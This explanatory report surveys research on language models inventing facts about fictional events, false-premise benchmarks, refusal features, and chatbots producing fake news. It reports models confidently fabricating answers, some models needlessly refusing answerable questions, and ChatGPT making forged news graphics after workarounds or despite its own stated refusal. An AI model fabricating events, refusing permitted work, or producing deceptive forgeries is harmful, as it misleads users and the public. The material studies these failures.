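For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, while one who used the stated penalty would adopt it. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that the scoring changes which method looks best, but it doesn't establish the larger claim that developers would train more cautious models if the popular benchmarks changed.

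The paper acknowledges that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A resident who asks about Dunmarrow's housing market will not add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to abstain only when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

By the spring of 2026, developers had only partly changed their scoring. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, so guessing raises the expected score when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Google still used accuracy as its main figure for Gemini 3 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't give numerical scores. None of the three approaches includes telling the model the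 penalty in advance.

Training a model to respond to a stated penalty has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to train a single model to follow any threshold in the prompt, using the same t/(1 − t) penalty in the reward. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because training on many thresholds at once gave too noisy a signal. Other researchers have argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every level of risk.

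A threshold is only useful if something inside the model tracks how likely its answer is to be right. There is some evidence that models do track this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, confidence estimates based on output probabilities predicted when the models would abstain. The confidence the models stated in words was less accurate.

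### Familiar names and the default refusal

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside a model that determines whether it answers or abstains. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features became active when the prompt named an athlete or film the model could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar.

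*Do I Know This Entity?* reports that artificially changing the strength of these features could make the model refuse questions about well-known names, or invent facts about unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features in the base model, which had only been pretrained. The same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use.

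Researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Outside a chat, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When they asked about the same obscure name in a chat, it wrote that it had no record of such a person. Features associated with being unable to answer seem to be active by default in a chat. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. When the researchers activated these "known" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

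The arrangement can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, and suppressing these strongly enough made the model decline in his case too. His name was familiar enough for the model to answer, even though it lacked the requested fact.

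Changing the features changed the replies, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the Anthropic team had to use changes much larger than the features' natural activity to get clear effects. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, so the features are only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues tested only English prompts, but a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found shared features across languages in one of the same small Google models. In Arabic, that model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the features worked on this false claim as they did on correct ones. They seem to track whether a name is familiar, regardless of whether the facts attached to it are correct.

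None of this work traced an invented local event, so applying it to one is an inference. Suppose Dunmarrow appeared a few dozen times in a model's training data, mostly in football results and railway timetables. The name might be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model had learned nothing about the town's housing. The model would then continue with what usually follows "housing crisis" in reports from other places, such as closed flats, rising rents and a worried official. Once the first sentence had asserted the crisis, every later word would depend on it, and the model would be less likely to retract the claim.

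If this is right, a model should be more likely to invent events in half-familiar towns than in towns absent from its training data, where it still declines to answer, or in large cities, where it has more facts to draw on. Someone could test this by asking about the same invented event in towns that differ in how often they appear in a model's training data. Gemma gave a detailed location for the made-up "Delta Air train crash", which fits the pattern, since the airline is familiar and the crash is not. But even a wholly unfamiliar name does not reliably prevent invention. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models made-up species names and expressly allowed them to answer "NA", yet the share of invented answers ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent.

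## What happens when the question takes the event for granted?

Researchers have measured how often models accept false premises like the one in "What caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis?", and their results range from zero to more than 90 percent. Much of the variation depends on whether a model answers from memory or from a text in its prompt.

### Invented names

The largest test is PhantomBench, by Jung and Gonen. It contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. The researchers made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made each event by taking a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Battle for", and adding a rarer word from another name in the same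 category, which gave "Battle for Wagner". This produced 109,573 candidates. They removed 31,001 after searching for exact matches, then thinned out names with overused phrases.

Some of the questions asked whether the named thing existed. Others assumed that it did, and asked what it was, when it happened or where. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 23 models under test, judged whether each reply abstained. Any reply that gave information about the named thing as if it were real counted as a hallucination. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's judgments agreed with those of four human readers at least as well as the readers agreed with one another.

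The table shows the percentage of replies that treated an invented name as real, for a subset of 1,200 names, of which 1,100 are events in a broad sense that includes festivals and conferences. The highest average, 86.7 percent, was for Gemma 3 12B on questions about meaning, and it is not typical. Across all question types, Gemma 3 12B averaged 73.3 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 7.3 percent.

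| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

The wording of the question made a very large difference. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, treated fewer than 5 percent of the names as real when asked whether the events existed, but 80 percent when asked where they had taken place. The model could usually detect that something was wrong with the name, but did so only when the question raised the possibility. This is probably because "no" is an ordinary answer to "Is this a real event?", whereas a place name usually follows "Where did it happen?"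 in the training text.

Other results support this. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes an earlier study of health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. Wizwand's *Error Correction on 300 False Premises*, an online table of benchmark results, lists GPT-5.1 as correcting 96.3 percent of false premises in isolation but only 10 percent in context, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as correcting 99 percent in isolation and 68.3 percent in context. The table does not describe the contexts, so it is weaker evidence than PhantomBench.

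The commercial Gemini models did much better than Gemma 3 12B but worse than the smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. Newer versions were not always better, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. Jung and Gonen did not test any commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's own test of false premises. Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 80.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tests use different questions, so their results can't be used to rank Claude against Gemini, but they suggest that strong models of early 2026 still went along with a substantial share of false premises.

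### From names to events

The category in PhantomBench closest to a housing crisis is "social issue", which has 1,854 invented names such as "Dock Hill miners' strike". On average, the six small models that answered the full set confirmed that such an event existed in 19.9 percent of replies and explained what it was about in 34.0 percent. The averages over all categories were 16.2 and 33.4 percent, so the results for crises or strikes are roughly similar to those for technical terms. The models did better on invented elections, at 9.1 and 24.6 percent, perhaps because real elections follow a known calendar.

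Some of PhantomBench's invented event names, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", are odd enough to invite suspicion, and human raters found the invented names less specific than real ones. A real user might instead ask about "Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis", which describes something that happens in many towns. Models hallucinated somewhat more often about names that looked more plausible, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The rates for a plausible local crisis could therefore be higher than those in PhantomBench. However, the year 2026 might prompt a model to mention its training cutoff, an effect that PhantomBench doesn't isolate.

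Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things that appear no more than 15 times in their collection of documents. Across models and question types, abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on these rare things (0.78), but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). This matters for local news. If Dunmarrow had suffered a real but little-reported crisis, a model might treat it much as it treats an invented one, either declining to discuss it or making up the details.

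### An audit of a model on consumer devices

Small models increasingly run inside phones and laptops, where no company's server checks the output. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1 percent of them (95 percent confidence interval, 60.0 to 77.3 percent). Three models of similar size made up answers to far fewer of the same questions, with rates of 26.4 percent for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3 percent for Ministral 3B.

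The researchers counted an answer as made up if the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Apple's model easily met that threshold. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers used a fixed list of phrases to decide whether a reply had rejected the premise, so they could have counted an unusually worded rejection as a mistake. They ran the other models through an online service instead of on a device, and did not record which version of Apple's model they used. These weaknesses make the exact gap uncertain, but they probably don't account for a gap of more than 40 points.

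A single hallucination rate for a model is close to meaningless without a description of the test. Gemma 3 4B went along with 26.4 percent of the false premises in this audit, but Jung and Gonen measured 90.1 percent for it on invented medical terms, using different items and different scoring.

### Answering from a text

In contrast to these results, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found no made-up answers in 5,760 attempts. Eliav used a program to generate a fictional reference work about 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, then put between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it into the prompts of five models. Some questions asked for facts that the text never gave, and every reply to these was either a statement that the information was missing or a refusal to answer.

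The 5,760 replies came from about 120 different questions of this kind, 20 for each of six text lengths, repeated across models, layouts and attempts, so the result is narrower than the number of replies suggests. A model that declined everything would also have scored zero, as Eliav acknowledges. But with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, the same models correctly answered at least 98 percent of the questions about stated facts, so they were not declining everything at those lengths.

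Other questions contained a false statement, such as "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" when the text gave 412 thousand. No model agreed with more than 8.3 percent of these statements at any combination of layout and length, but refusals rose as the texts got longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6 percent at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8 percent at 512,000. These refusals were needless because the text gave the correct width.

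Gemini 3.5 Flash took part in both tests. When asked from memory what an invented entity was, it answered as if the entity were real 18.9 percent of the time, but it never made up a fact that was missing from the fictional reference work. A model can compare a question with all of a text in its prompt, but its weights contain no complete record to check. If nothing about Dunmarrow's housing comes up, the crisis may never have happened, the training data may have missed it, or the model may have failed to retain it.

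Giving a model a text does not always solve the problem. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fictional news. GPT-4o wrote 15 storylines of ten events each, with made-up people and organisations, and 1,800 news articles about them. A model received a question with up to 120 of these articles and chose from seven options, one of which was that the question had no answer. In one storyline, a blogger doubts whether a certification programme will be "robust enough". The false-premise question asks what she questioned about the programme's cost, although she had not questioned the cost.

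The best of the seven downloadable models, Qwen2.5 14B, recognised 42.8 percent of the false-premise questions as unanswerable, and the larger Qwen2.5 32B recognised 38.6 percent. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, recognised 0.6 percent, below the 14.3 percent expected from random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 percent on a sample, but correctly answered 88 percent of the answerable questions that required combining facts from two events. Human annotators agreed with the intended answers 94 percent of the time, so faulty questions account for only a small part of the low scores.

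These were older models, which probably accounts for part of the difference from Eliav's results. The questions were also harder, because the options included the correct answer to a nearly identical question. A model that matched the blogger and the programme but overlooked the word "cost" would choose that answer. Eliav's missing facts had no such near match. If a user gave a model real articles about rising rents in Dunmarrow and asked about its housing crisis, the task would be closer to Glockner and colleagues' version, since the articles would contain plenty of material that almost fits.

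The text itself can also be false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put one false statement in a labelled field of the prompt and asked questions that depended on it. In their main tests, when an unmodified Qwen3-8B answered as if the statement were true, it almost always named the prompt as its source. In a smaller experiment with 80 false facts, 30 percent of its replies treated the false fact as true, and 8 percent of all replies did so without naming the source, which is roughly a quarter of the replies that accepted the fact. The judge also counted mentions in the model's reasoning, which many products hide, so a user might see the source named less often than the judge did.

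Naming the source lets the reader see that the claim has not been checked. Training can remove this habit. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true, to get models that would act on false facts during safety tests. After this training, Qwen3-8B adopted a new false fact as its own knowledge in 86 percent of its replies to simple questions, up from 9 percent. The trained models also added details. Given one false sentence about Antarctic ice thickening by 47 metres, a Llama model added a research consortium, a peak measurement and a lead scientist, "Dr. Helena Vasquez-Marsh".

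A question with a false premise also puts a false claim in the prompt, but without labeling it as someone's claim. A model could treat the premise as the user's claim and attribute it in the same way, with words such as "you mention a housing crisis".

### What helps, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to ask whether the event happened before asking about its causes. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented name as real in 9.0 percent of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 27.7 percent when asked about its location. These questions were asked separately, however, so the results don't show whether answering "no" would keep the model from inventing details later in the same conversation.

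Telling a model to reason step by step has mixed effects. In Glockner and colleagues' test, this instruction raised Phi-3 mini's score on false premises from 0.6 to 41.9 percent. But its accuracy on answerable questions that combined two facts fell from 79.8 to 53.8 percent, because it now declined many questions it could have answered. Qwen2.5 32B became slightly better at those answerable questions and worse at false premises, dropping from 38.6 to 31.8 percent. To capture both sides, the researchers combined accuracy on answerable questions (a) with accuracy on unanswerable ones (u):

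score = 2au / (a + u)

A model that declines every question scores zero because a = 0, and one that never declines scores zero because u = 0. With a = 0.8 and u = 0.2, the score is 0.32, below the ordinary average of 0.5, so a model can't make up for poor abstention with good answers.

Training a model to reason at length seems to make it worse at declining unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and found that such training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. This drop is plausible if the training mostly rewards reaching an answer, as common benchmarks do. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Specialist training has unpredictable effects. In PhantomBench, medical training cut Gemma 3 4B's hallucination rate on invented medical terms from 90.1 to 47.2 percent,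 but legal training raised Mistral 7B's rate on legal terms from 63.8 to 89.7 percent.

Some developers have nevertheless made progress. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from all developers accepted the nonsense at least half the time on BullshitBench, a benchmark of nonsensical questions. Arena, a website that compares AI models, later reported clear rejection rates from 2 to 91 percent across 88 model configurations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. So how developers build their models affects the problem. But nonsense can be recognized from the wording of the question, while a housing crisis in a small town is believable, so a model that is good at spotting nonsense may still accept an invented event.

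The largest reduction came from having the model abstain when its repeated answers disagree, a safeguard that Kalai and colleagues had tried. Pandey and colleagues applied it to Apple's model with five answers per question instead of two. On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0 to 2.6 percent. But the model now answered only 28.2 percent of 103 ordinary factual questions. Its right answers fell from 44 to 24, and its wrong answers from 59 to 5. Avoiding 54 errors is worth losing 20 correct answers for a model that is wrong more often than right. A more accurate model would benefit less, because it would have fewer errors to avoid and more correct answers to lose.

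A model can also be too cautious on one task and not cautious enough on another, so developers can't adjust caution as a single setting. Apple's model refused 18.4 percent of harmless requests for summaries, while the other three models refused none, and Apple's more permissive mode made no real difference. Yet of the four models, Apple's made up the most answers to false-premise questions.

The right amount of caution depends on how common false premises are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 questions contain one, and a safeguard catches 18 of them but also refuses 5 percent of the other 980. It would prevent 18 fabricated answers but cause 49 needless refusals. A less accurate check can easily do more harm than good, and *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of a question's assumptions makes a model worse at answering questions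 in general.

### A good answer about Dunmarrow

The following constructed example shows how a model without web search might reply well to "What caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis?"

> I don't know of a housing crisis in Dunmarrow in 2026. My information may not extend to 2026 and is often limited for small towns, so I can't rule one out. Did you read about it somewhere? The local newspaper and the council's count of homeless households should show whether something happened. I can explain what usually causes housing shortages, but that wouldn't tell you about Dunmarrow.

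The reply doesn't state that there was no crisis, and it discusses the general causes of housing shortages separately from the town. A reply that listed closed flats and rising rents under the heading "Dunmarrow" would mislead even if it opened with a warning.

"The causes of the Dunmarrow crisis remain unclear" also sounds cautious, but it assumes that the crisis happened. Jung and Gonen's count of abstentions includes replies like this, which withhold a detail but assume that the thing exists. Such replies fail a reader who wants to know whether the crisis happened, so the hallucination rates Jung and Gonen report somewhat understate the problem.

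If the user had pasted in the council's minutes for the year, the model could be more definite and reply that they mention no housing crisis. The user could check that against the minutes, but it would still leave open whether the council had failed to discuss a housing crisis.

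## Will models write fake news when asked to?

Most popular chatbots will at least sometimes write fake news on request. How often they will depends on which company made the chatbot, which news organisation the fake imitates and how well known the falsehood is.

### The CORRECTIV test

In the summer of 2026 CORRECTIV, a non-profit newsroom in Germany, asked four chatbots for social media graphics and screenshots that made false claims and looked like the work of real news organisations. The test therefore covered written claims and images together. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, the four most used AI tools in Germany according to the industry association Bitkom. CORRECTIV published the results on August 3.

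The eight false claims included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, the overthrow of the government, a Russian declaration of war, and falsehoods about climate change, vaccines and election fraud, according to Schäfer's *Fake News*. Most of the fakes were meant to imitate Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, because CORRECTIV had already found forged Tagesschau posts on social media. One of those posts, from late July and apparently made with ChatGPT, claimed a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade. The table is based on Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*.

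| Chatbot | What it produced | Visible AI label |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Most of the fakes immediately, the rest after simple workarounds; the most convincing results | No |
| Gemini | Fakes of German and English-language outlets, with visible flaws such as errors in the text | No |
| Copilot | Posts in the style of Tagesschau | Always |
| Meta AI | One graphic, without the requested false claim | No |

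ChatGPT sometimes made a fake more convincing than the request required. It placed a forged Tagesschau article in a browser window on a computer desktop and commented that this made the impression of a real screenshot "even more realistic". In another case, ChatGPT replied that it could not make a graphic that imitates a real news brand and presents an unsupported claim as fact, then produced the graphic anyway. A written refusal is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard worked. Perhaps one part of the product generated the refusal and could not stop another part from generating the image.

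When CORRECTIV tried a few other outlets, ChatGPT readily imitated the tabloid Bild and CORRECTIV itself, but its safeguards blocked imitations of the New York Times and the BBC. CORRECTIV asked OpenAI why the safeguards seemed to differ by outlet or country. OpenAI replied only that it was constantly improving its safeguards and that deceiving others with ChatGPT violates its policies.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI tests its safeguards more thoroughly in English. Another is that it protects certain brands individually, with the New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, an obvious candidate. Later results fit the second explanation somewhat better. *Klingbeil und Epstein* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In the test, ChatGPT made false front pages of the Wall Street Journal and the Frankfurter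 Allgemeine Zeitung, both claiming that the German politician Lars Klingbeil had visited Jeffrey Epstein's island. The problem remained at the end of August, four weeks after CORRECTIV's findings, when *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (Sommerhalder, 2026) reported that chatbots would also forge posts by Swiss media and that ChatGPT had the most serious gaps in its safeguards.

CORRECTIV warned that its test was not an overall verdict on the four products, since other prompts or outlets could give different results. Eight claims are also too few for a reliable compliance rate, meaning the share of requests for false content that a model fulfils. The test provides little evidence about plain text, because safeguards can recognise a logo or a chancellor's name, and a 400-word article about rents in Dunmarrow that isn't attributed to a real newspaper contains neither.

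### Compliance rates

Compliance rates were very high in early tests. In 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories from its database. The version based on GPT-3.5 wrote 80 of them, and two months later GPT-4 wrote all 100, according to NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI*. GPT-4 was more capable and better at following instructions, evidently including some that it should have declined at the time.

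In a 2025 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Modi, Menz and colleagues instructed five models to answer health questions falsely and in an authoritative tone, then asked each model the same ten questions twice. All 20 answers from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta were false, compared with 8 of 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. The researchers gave the instructions through settings meant for software developers, so the rates do not apply directly to the public chatbots, and developers have since replaced all five models. The results still show that one company's model could decline a task that the other four accepted every time.

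NewsGuard's chatbot audits mix neutral questions, leading questions and requests from a user who openly wants false content, so their results are not compliance rates, though people often quote them that way. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten most popular chatbots gave false information in about one answer in three. The rate was 57 percent for Inflection's Pi, 47 percent for Perplexity, 40 percent for ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, and around 35 percent for Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. A chatbot could reach 33 percent by fulfilling every malicious request and answering everything else correctly, or by refusing every malicious request and getting half of the other answers wrong. The overall rate therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot writes false content on request or how often it answers other questions incorrectly.

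*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when asked about them. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reported in September that the Brennan Center, an American institute for law and policy, had found a similar result for election myths. Text chatbots rejected the well-known conspiracy theories, though often with errors in the details, while image generators still produced convincing election fakes. In 2026, NewsGuard also asked three voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT and Gemini complied, but Alexa+ declined, which Amazon credited to its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations.

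These results suggest that chatbots have become much better at rejecting false claims than at refusing to write them. Even the better results come from tests of falsehoods that fact-checkers had already written about. A model can reject a famous myth because its training data or a web search contains the rebuttal, but no rebuttal exists for a newly invented crisis. No published test seems to have measured how often current models write a plain news article about a new, plausible local event that never happened. Models probably comply often, because the request looks like an ordinary writing task.

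### A train crash in Gansu

An early police case involved this kind of story. In late April 2023, police in the Kongtong district of Pingliang, a city in the Chinese province of Gansu, noticed an article that falsely reported that a train had killed nine construction workers. More than 20 accounts on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu, had posted versions of the story, which had collected over 15,000 clicks by the time the police found them.

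The police traced the accounts to a man surnamed Hong and searched his home in Dongguan, in southern China. According to their statement, he had given ChatGPT elements of popular news stories from earlier years and used it to produce different versions of the same crash story, so that the platform would not reject them as duplicates. He wanted to earn money from the clicks. The police detained him on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad offence that usually carries up to five years in prison. Chinese media described the case as the first of its kind under rules on AI-generated content that took effect that January.

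Everything known about Hong's method comes from the police, and Chinese authorities also charge government critics with the same offence. The account is plausible, though, because it does not require much from the model. Hong could have invented a crash without help, and ChatGPT saved him from writing it up more than 20 times. The death toll and the victims' occupation made the story precise, but the authorities could refute it quickly because railways record their accidents.

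### Influence operations

Hong wanted clicks, but governments and their contractors also use language models for political ends. Of these cases, Storm-1516 comes closest to inventing events. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads staged videos and false stories through websites posing as news outlets. Before the German election of February 2025, CORRECTIV and NewsGuard identified more than 100 German-language websites that the operation had prepared. In one story, the operation claimed that the German army was mobilising 500,000 men for a mission in Eastern Europe.

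In that case, the model was used mainly to fill the rest of the website with articles, so that a visitor who followed a link to the false story found what looked like a working news site. The security company Recorded Future reported later in 2025 that a closely related network was running its own modified versions of Meta's Llama model. An operator who runs a model on its own computers does not need a company's permission and has no account for a company to ban.

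NewsGuard counted about 56 million views for five false claims that Storm-1516 spread about France between December 2024 and March 2025. Views are a weak measure of influence because they include people who scrolled past or recognised the fake, and possibly automated accounts. The figure also covers posts with videos, so it doesn't measure how much the generated text contributed.

OpenAI's records show in more detail what operators ask a chatbot to do. In October 2026 the company described an Iranian operation it named "Bogus Bylines", which *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) examines. The operators placed articles in real online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. They gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission guidelines, had it check the draft against the guidelines and suggest improvements, and then had it write the email to the editors. ChatGPT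 also wrote the biography of one of the invented journalists.

OpenAI found that the operation's articles were published or republished almost 100 times in more than a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, a rough upper limit on how many people read the articles there. The operation invented its authors, but there is no evidence that it also invented events. OpenAI did not find that ChatGPT had written all of the articles or that all of them contained false claims. The case is still a warning to editors about invented events, because a publication that doesn't verify that an author exists is unlikely to notice if the author's article describes a strike that never happened.

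Publishing generated text does not guarantee that people will read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of generated posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The number of views seems to have depended on how popular the posting accounts were. This is consistent with Bogus Bylines, whose operators used the audiences of existing publications.

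### What the developers' rules allow

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave don't ban invented news as such. By default, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to mislead the user, but the user can lift this rule, for example by setting up a role-play. The spec favours creative work, and models should assume good intentions but treat an otherwise acceptable request differently if the user reveals a harmful purpose. OpenAI's usage policies, which apply to people rather than models, prohibit fraud, impersonation and election interference. ChatGPT's forged Tagesschau posts therefore show that OpenAI's product doesn't always follow the company's rules.

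Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. A sincere assertion is the model's own statement that something is true. An assertion is performative when both sides know it doesn't express the model's own view, as in a persuasive essay or a character's lines in a play. Claude's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. The rules on harm govern whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else. Under those rules, Claude weighs how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and how much Claude's help would add to what is already available.

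Suppose that three people ask for a news report on the Dunmarrow housing crisis, and each explains why.

A novelist might ask a model to write a newspaper front page for a chapter in which the town falls apart. The novelist and the model both know that the crisis is fictional, so the article is a performative assertion, and the risk to others is small. The model should write it under either company's rules. A one-sentence warning before the article is enough, and a warning in the middle of the page would spoil the chapter.

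A teacher wants an exercise in spotting false news. The purpose is again legitimate, but the article will reach pupils, who may photograph it and send it on. The model should comply and put the word "fictional" in the headline, or suggest a made-up town if the pupils live in Dunmarrow. The teacher can cover the label during the exercise.

Suppose a hoaxer asks Claude for a news article about an invented crisis, hoping that residents will panic and sell their houses cheaply. Claude should refuse because the article would harm the residents, who are not part of the conversation and would read it as a sincere report. Claude would not be lying to the hoaxer by writing it, since the hoaxer knows as well as a novelist would that there was no crisis. The distinction between sincere and performative assertion therefore doesn't explain why Claude should refuse.

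These three are easy because they give their reasons. A hoaxer with any sense would type the bare request, or claim to be a novelist. A resident who has heard a rumour might also type the bare request, and would take the article for news. For such cases Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. A constructed example of such a reply:

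> I know of no housing crisis in Dunmarrow, so I have written this as fiction. "FICTIONAL REPORT: Families wait for new homes after Kestrel Lane closes …"

The opening sentence corrects the resident and does the novelist no harm. It also makes the article performative for everyone who reads the whole reply, because they can't mistake it for the model's own account of events. It does not stop the hoaxer, who can delete the sentence and the label in a few seconds.

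### Refusing or complying with a label

Whether that reply is better than a refusal depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Let q be the share of requests that come from hoaxers, b the benefit to each honest user, h the harm a successful hoax does, and m the chance that a refusal would actually prevent it. Ignoring any effect of the label, complying does more good than harm if

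(1 − q) · b > q · m · h

If 1 percent of requests come from hoaxers and a refusal would prevent one hoax in five, complying is better as long as the harm from a hoax is less than 495 times the benefit to an honest user. If a refusal would prevent every hoax, the limit falls to 99 times. These numbers are made up, but with any numbers, the case for refusing is weaker when refusals prevent fewer hoaxes.

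Refusals appear to do little to stop well-funded operators. According to OpenAI, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and that was by then also using other companies' tools. Less determined users have alternatives too. Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) reports that an "uncensored" chatbot was spreading conspiracy theories about Europe.

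Refusals can still be useful. Someone like Hong, who wants easy money from clicks, may give up if the easiest tool refuses, whereas a state agency has staff to find another. A refusal also keeps the developer from taking part, which matters to many people even when the hoax goes ahead. The harm from a hoax can be large. A false report of a train crash frightens the families of everyone on the line, and a false declaration of war could do far more harm.

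The case for a label is strongest when honest readers pass the text on, because they have no reason to remove the label. But people have to notice it. Readers shared the invented Bridgeton murder story despite a vague note about AI at the end. The word "fictional" in a headline is harder to miss and, unlike a notice about AI, tells readers that the event did not happen.

On balance, writing the article with a clear label is the better default when the town is unnamed or fictional, because honest uses are common and a refusal prevents little. The balance shifts when a request adds a real broadcaster's logo, a real official's name or an emergency. Few novelists need a perfect forgery of Tagesschau, and a satirist can use an obviously altered name, so b is small while h is large. In the CORRECTIV test, Copilot put a small "AI-Generated" label on a realistic forgery. This is a weak safeguard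 because anyone can crop the label out, and it doesn't correct the false claim.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, imposes two duties that concern generated news text.

Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, have the more visible duty. They must disclose that a text is AI-generated if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", so a website that publishes generated local news without review must label it. Deployers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A newspaper can therefore print a generated article on council housing without a label if its editors have checked it.

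The other duty requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, as far as this is technically feasible. The mark need not be visible to readers. This duty may start later for systems already on the market before August 2026, because the European Commission proposed giving them extra time in November 2025. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

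Right after mentioning the new rules, Notebookcheck notes that only one provider in the CORRECTIV test put a visible label on its images. This doesn't show that the others broke the law. CORRECTIV must have done most of its testing before the rules took effect, because it published the results one day after. The rules also don't require providers to add a visible label. Deployers are responsible for visibly disclosing deepfakes, and a forged Tagesschau post would probably count as one.

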